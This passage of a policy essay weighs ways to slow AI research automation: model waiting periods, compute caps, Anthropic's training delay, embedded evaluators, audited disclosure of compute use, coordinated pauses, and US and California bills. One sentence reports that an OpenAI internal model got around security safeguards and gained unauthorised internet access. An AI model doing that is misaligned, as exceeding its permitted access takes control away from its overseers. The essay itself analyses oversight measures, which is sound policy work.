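| 14-day waiting period | Full research automation | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full research automation | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
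| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for the waiting periods and the training delay are medians, and those for the longer waiting period have wide ranges. For that period, Lifland generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The 14-day figures depend on companies continuing to wait throughout the acceleration. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying a training run. Larsen and Dean call their figure a rough estimate and think even an extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

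Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in the model, and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their results are close to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the same group's modelling.

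On these estimates, each day of waiting delays full automation by about a day and later milestones by about two. Delaying a training run by a day sets dangerous capabilities back by less than two hours. A training delay is a poor way to slow research, though it can still be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to improve its security.

elifland and romeo consider a compute cap and a limit on the age of models about equally good, with a slight preference for the cap. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and an age limit has more benefits in the long run.

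If a waiting period covers only models that are much better than their predecessors, a developer could avoid it by making many small improvements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed the waiting period, so that small improvements add up. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the waiting period would begin on that date. Until it ended, staff could use the model only for safety testing. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90, and the auditor could allow early use of a named model to deal with an emergency.

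Developers could keep training the model during the wait. annawang chose not to forbid this because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would build up unused improvements in the meantime.

### What Anthropic announced in November

Anthropic adopted two of these requirements on November 30, 2026. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It also promised that when a model advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

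Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that improve its models to alignment, security and similar work, after moving dozens earlier. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and had limited internal use of one model. By then Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

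Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the training delay, "but far from all". The AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days suggests that it will make up for nearly all of the delay. The two claims may be about different delays, since Anthropic's next model could be weeks late even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. The estimate also covers only the training delay, and moving so many people away from capabilities research should slow that research further.

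Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If it takes six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, six waits would add only 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because research would continue during each wait. Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors do. In the rough calculation above, a company that was the only one to adopt a 90-day wait would make software progress at about four fifths of the pace of an otherwise identical rival.

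In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic by pointing to the staff it had moved and its work on security. Archimedes asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished the initial training of some models and be about to spend the time and chips on later stages of training anyway. A third reader thought an employee would expose a fake delay.

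Lifland welcomed the announcement as a step in the right direction and saw the 14-day wait as useful practice for longer ones. Anthropic is testing the wait on itself and would face little penalty for abandoning it, because it has promised only an experiment.

### Paying a cost in advance

Anthropic's measures can also serve as a signal. In the earlier example of the honouring condition, once the stakes had doubled, *C* was 20, *B* was 16 and *P* was still 3, so the developer broke its promise. Money or time it had already given up wouldn't have changed this calculation, because breaking the promise wouldn't recover either.

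A sacrifice can change other people's estimate of *B*, but it is weak evidence if the company loses little or even profits from it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, and the company may have lost some of its lead despite the rise. But if investors reward such announcements, careless companies will want to make them too.

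Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a delay that really set it back six weeks would use up about half its lead, while one that set it back three days would use up about 3 percent. Outsiders would need to see how Anthropic used its chips and staff during the delay to know which figure was closer.

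Some advance spending, such as Anthropic's work on security, lowers *C* directly. Moving staff to alignment work also leaves fewer people idle when capabilities research stops, and fewer with a reason to oppose the pause.

Employees who want a pause can make a company lose more if it breaks its promise. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A company that broke a pause commitment might lose some of these people, which would raise *P*. But the signers asked for tools, not a pause, so their signatures don't show that they would resign over a broken promise.

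### Evaluators inside the company

A developer is penalized for breaking its promise only if it gets caught. Suppose the penalty is 6 and the chance of getting caught is 50 percent, which makes *P* equal to 3. If evaluators raise that chance to 90 percent, *P* rises to 5.4. When the stakes double, *B* + *P* is then 21.4, which is more than 20, so the developer keeps its promise. It would keep its promise until the stakes reached 2.7 times their original level, compared with 1.5 times when the chance of getting caught was 50 percent.

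Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and Amodei reports that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

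Employee-like access would help with some of the problems METR faced when it assessed Anthropic's pace and the company could refuse individual requests. Evaluators who work alongside staff could also notice if a team continued forbidden experiments under another name. But they would raise *P* only if they could publish what they found and the company couldn't end their access as soon as they found something.

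Evaluators could also affect *B*. Managers who doubt that a model is dangerous may change their minds after seeing evidence from people with no stake in its success. The evidence might equally reassure them and make them less willing to pause, perhaps rightly.

### Disclosing how a company uses its chips

Without outside checks, rivals would have to take a company's word that it has paused. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among capabilities research, other research and serving customers, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Each company would log every job run on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs, counting anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research even if it also improves safety.

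A longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests publishing the results every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all its computing power, a company that reported the permitted 15 percent might be using 21 percent, 40 percent more than the cap allows.

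They also want misreporting to have legal consequences. Companies could first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures, where a false statement carries more liability. Chief executives would then have a personal reason to check the figures.

Lifland's essay on disclosure argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development depends on this kind of verification. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor has to know that none of the company's chips are running the new model for research. The auditor also has to rule out less obvious routes, such as running the research through a supposed customer or using a competitor's newer model. A hidden data centre would let a company evade almost any rule.

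Like evaluators, disclosure raises *P* by making a breach easier to detect. It can also lower *C* if it persuades rivals to slow down. In the example with a leader six months ahead, a three-month pause cut the lead to three months. If the rival saw proof of the pause and stopped for half as long, the lead would fall only to four and a half months.

A rival could instead treat the disclosure as good news and speed up. In the earlier racing model, companies may behave more dangerously when they know how close they are to each other. Disclosing how a company divides its chips reveals less than disclosing what its models can do, so it may reassure rivals without showing them exactly how far they have to go.

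### Making the promise depend on rivals

A developer loses much less by pausing if its rivals pause too, because its lead stays the same. *C* then consists mainly of delayed revenue and any ground the pausing developers lose to companies outside the agreement.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme of this kind, in which a developer pauses some of its work when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the result and pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after taking adequate precautions. The first of the scheme's four versions is purely voluntary and relies on public pressure. A drafter could adapt the scheme to research automation by replacing the tests with a measure of the pace of progress.

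If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can carry on forever without breaking their promises. The agreement therefore has to name a date or an event, such as an auditor's announcement, that requires all of them to stop together. It must also specify who has to take part, or one small company could release everyone else by refusing to join.

The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both shown some interest in common limits. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access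 to the internet. Both companies have accepted some delay, though neither made its delay depend on the other's.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set level until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good, but not as good as the alternatives. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, doesn't reflect progress made after the initial training, and can be manipulated. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would make it look weaker than it was.

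A company could also promise to slow down without any trigger. Lifland gives the example of a 10 percent cap on research computing throughout the acceleration. This would avoid most disputes about measurement, because nobody would have to decide whether the pace had reached 1.9 or 2.1. But the promise would slow the company's research from the first day, even if the acceleration did not continue, so the company would have more reason to withdraw it early.

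An agreement among American companies would not include China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can risk slowing down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, an advantage that matters more than a few months of research. As AI does more of the research, the extra computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments. The United States could then make up lost progress faster after a pause, provided that export controls hold and its computing power isn't divided too widely. However, this national advantage won't stop one American company from overtaking another.

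### Putting the promise into law

A law can make the penalty grow with the stakes. If *P* had doubled along with *B* and *C* in the running example, the developer would have had 16 + 6 = 22 in favor of keeping the promise and 20 against. It would keep the promise at any speed as long as all three grew together. A fine set as a share of revenue comes closer to this than a fixed fine, because a company's revenue tends to grow as its models improve. A regulator that can physically prevent a training run or cut off a company's chips doesn't have to rely on the company's calculation.

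Amodei's proposed legislation includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. At first, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The government could also block the release, training or internal use of models that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

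Such a law would also apply to rivals, so it would lower *C* while raising *P*. That may explain why Amodei asks for 60 to 90 days by law but offers 14 voluntarily. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is much weaker. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it in *What's In A Name?* as a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors could make breaches easier to detect, but hiring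 them doesn't commit a company to pause.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. None had become law by December 4.

- The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause condition. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside companies. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage.
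- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A company could still use an unreleased model to speed up its research unless the regulator also blocked internal use.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a joint committee of both chambers as Congress's most promising way to deal with automated AI research.

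California may move faster. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on December 7, state lawmakers introduced a package that would include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The same day, Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to recursive self-improvement. The companies would have to publish independently verified safety reports every month, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The act is close to Larsen and Dean's proposal but would be legally binding.

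### Whether any of this can take effect in time

A measure meant to restrain research automation has to start before full automation arrives. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed its development. Earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Jurkovic also expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027, and cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that the current speed-up arrived months earlier than in the already aggressive *AI 2027* scenario.

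Others expect more time. Mowshowitz reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of the short forecasts. If full automation is still several years away, most of these measures could be ready in time. The table uses the end of 2027 as a test because a drafter who plans for 2030 cannot try again if automation arrives sooner.

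| Measure | Earliest start | Could it apply before the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its next frontier model | Yes, if the company keeps it |
| Outside auditors under the Accord | December 31, 2026 | Yes, but they don't slow research |
| Voluntary compute cap | January 2027 | Yes, if companies adopt it |
| California's compute cap | On signing if urgent, otherwise January 2028 | Only as an urgent law |
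| SAFE AI Act | 18 months after passage | No |

A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, but the legislature can make an urgent law take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. Jurkovic names two routes that might produce a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months, one through California and the other through persuading the companies themselves. Jurkovic thinks lobbying the federal government is promising only after an incident about ten times as severe as the recent one involving the AI company Hugging Face.

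Even a law that passes quickly may not be enforced for years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that the whole process would take four to six years, because a new agency needs funding and staff before it can spend another year or two writing rules. Congress could shorten the delay by putting the rule in the law. A 60-day wait needs less interpretation than a requirement that companies keep risk at an acceptable level, although someone would still have to decide which models the wait applied to.

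A voluntary measure could also give a law more time to take effect. Suppose full automation would otherwise arrive in December 2027. If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delayed it until February 2028, a law that takes effect 18 months after it passes would have had to pass by August 2026. If a 15 percent compute cap delayed it until December 2028, Congress would have until June 2027 to pass the law. The companies would have to adopt the cap in January and keep it for at least 18 months before the law could require any of them to follow it.
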